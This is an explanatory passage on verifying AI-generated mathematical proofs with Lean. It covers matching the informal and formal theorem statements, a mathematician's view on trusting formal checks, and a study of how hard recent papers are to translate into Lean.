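So a model's judgment is still useful alongside Lean, but the model only has to compare two statements rather than assess a proof that may run to a hundred pages. *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates research into Lean, instructs the model to match each clause of the English theorem to a part of the formal one. The model then checks the formal theorem for conditions that are missing from the English version, since an extra assumption can make a theorem much easier to prove. A mathematician can make the same comparison without reading the proof, provided the definitions behind the statement are also right. When Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's release, nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

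Some mathematicians want more than a formal check of a proof, even when the statement is right. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that his belief is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the argument himself. His point is about understanding and doesn't make the result any less likely to be true.

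The more practical limit is that much of modern mathematics can't yet be stated in Lean without a great deal of preparation. Browning and colleagues rated 207 recent papers from 1 to 5 by how hard their main theorems would be to translate. They translated 47 of the 77 in the two easiest groups, 3 of the 56 in the middle group, and none of the 74 in the two hardest, where Lean's library often lacks the basic definitions. For those papers, the choice is still between a human referee and a model reading ordinary prose.
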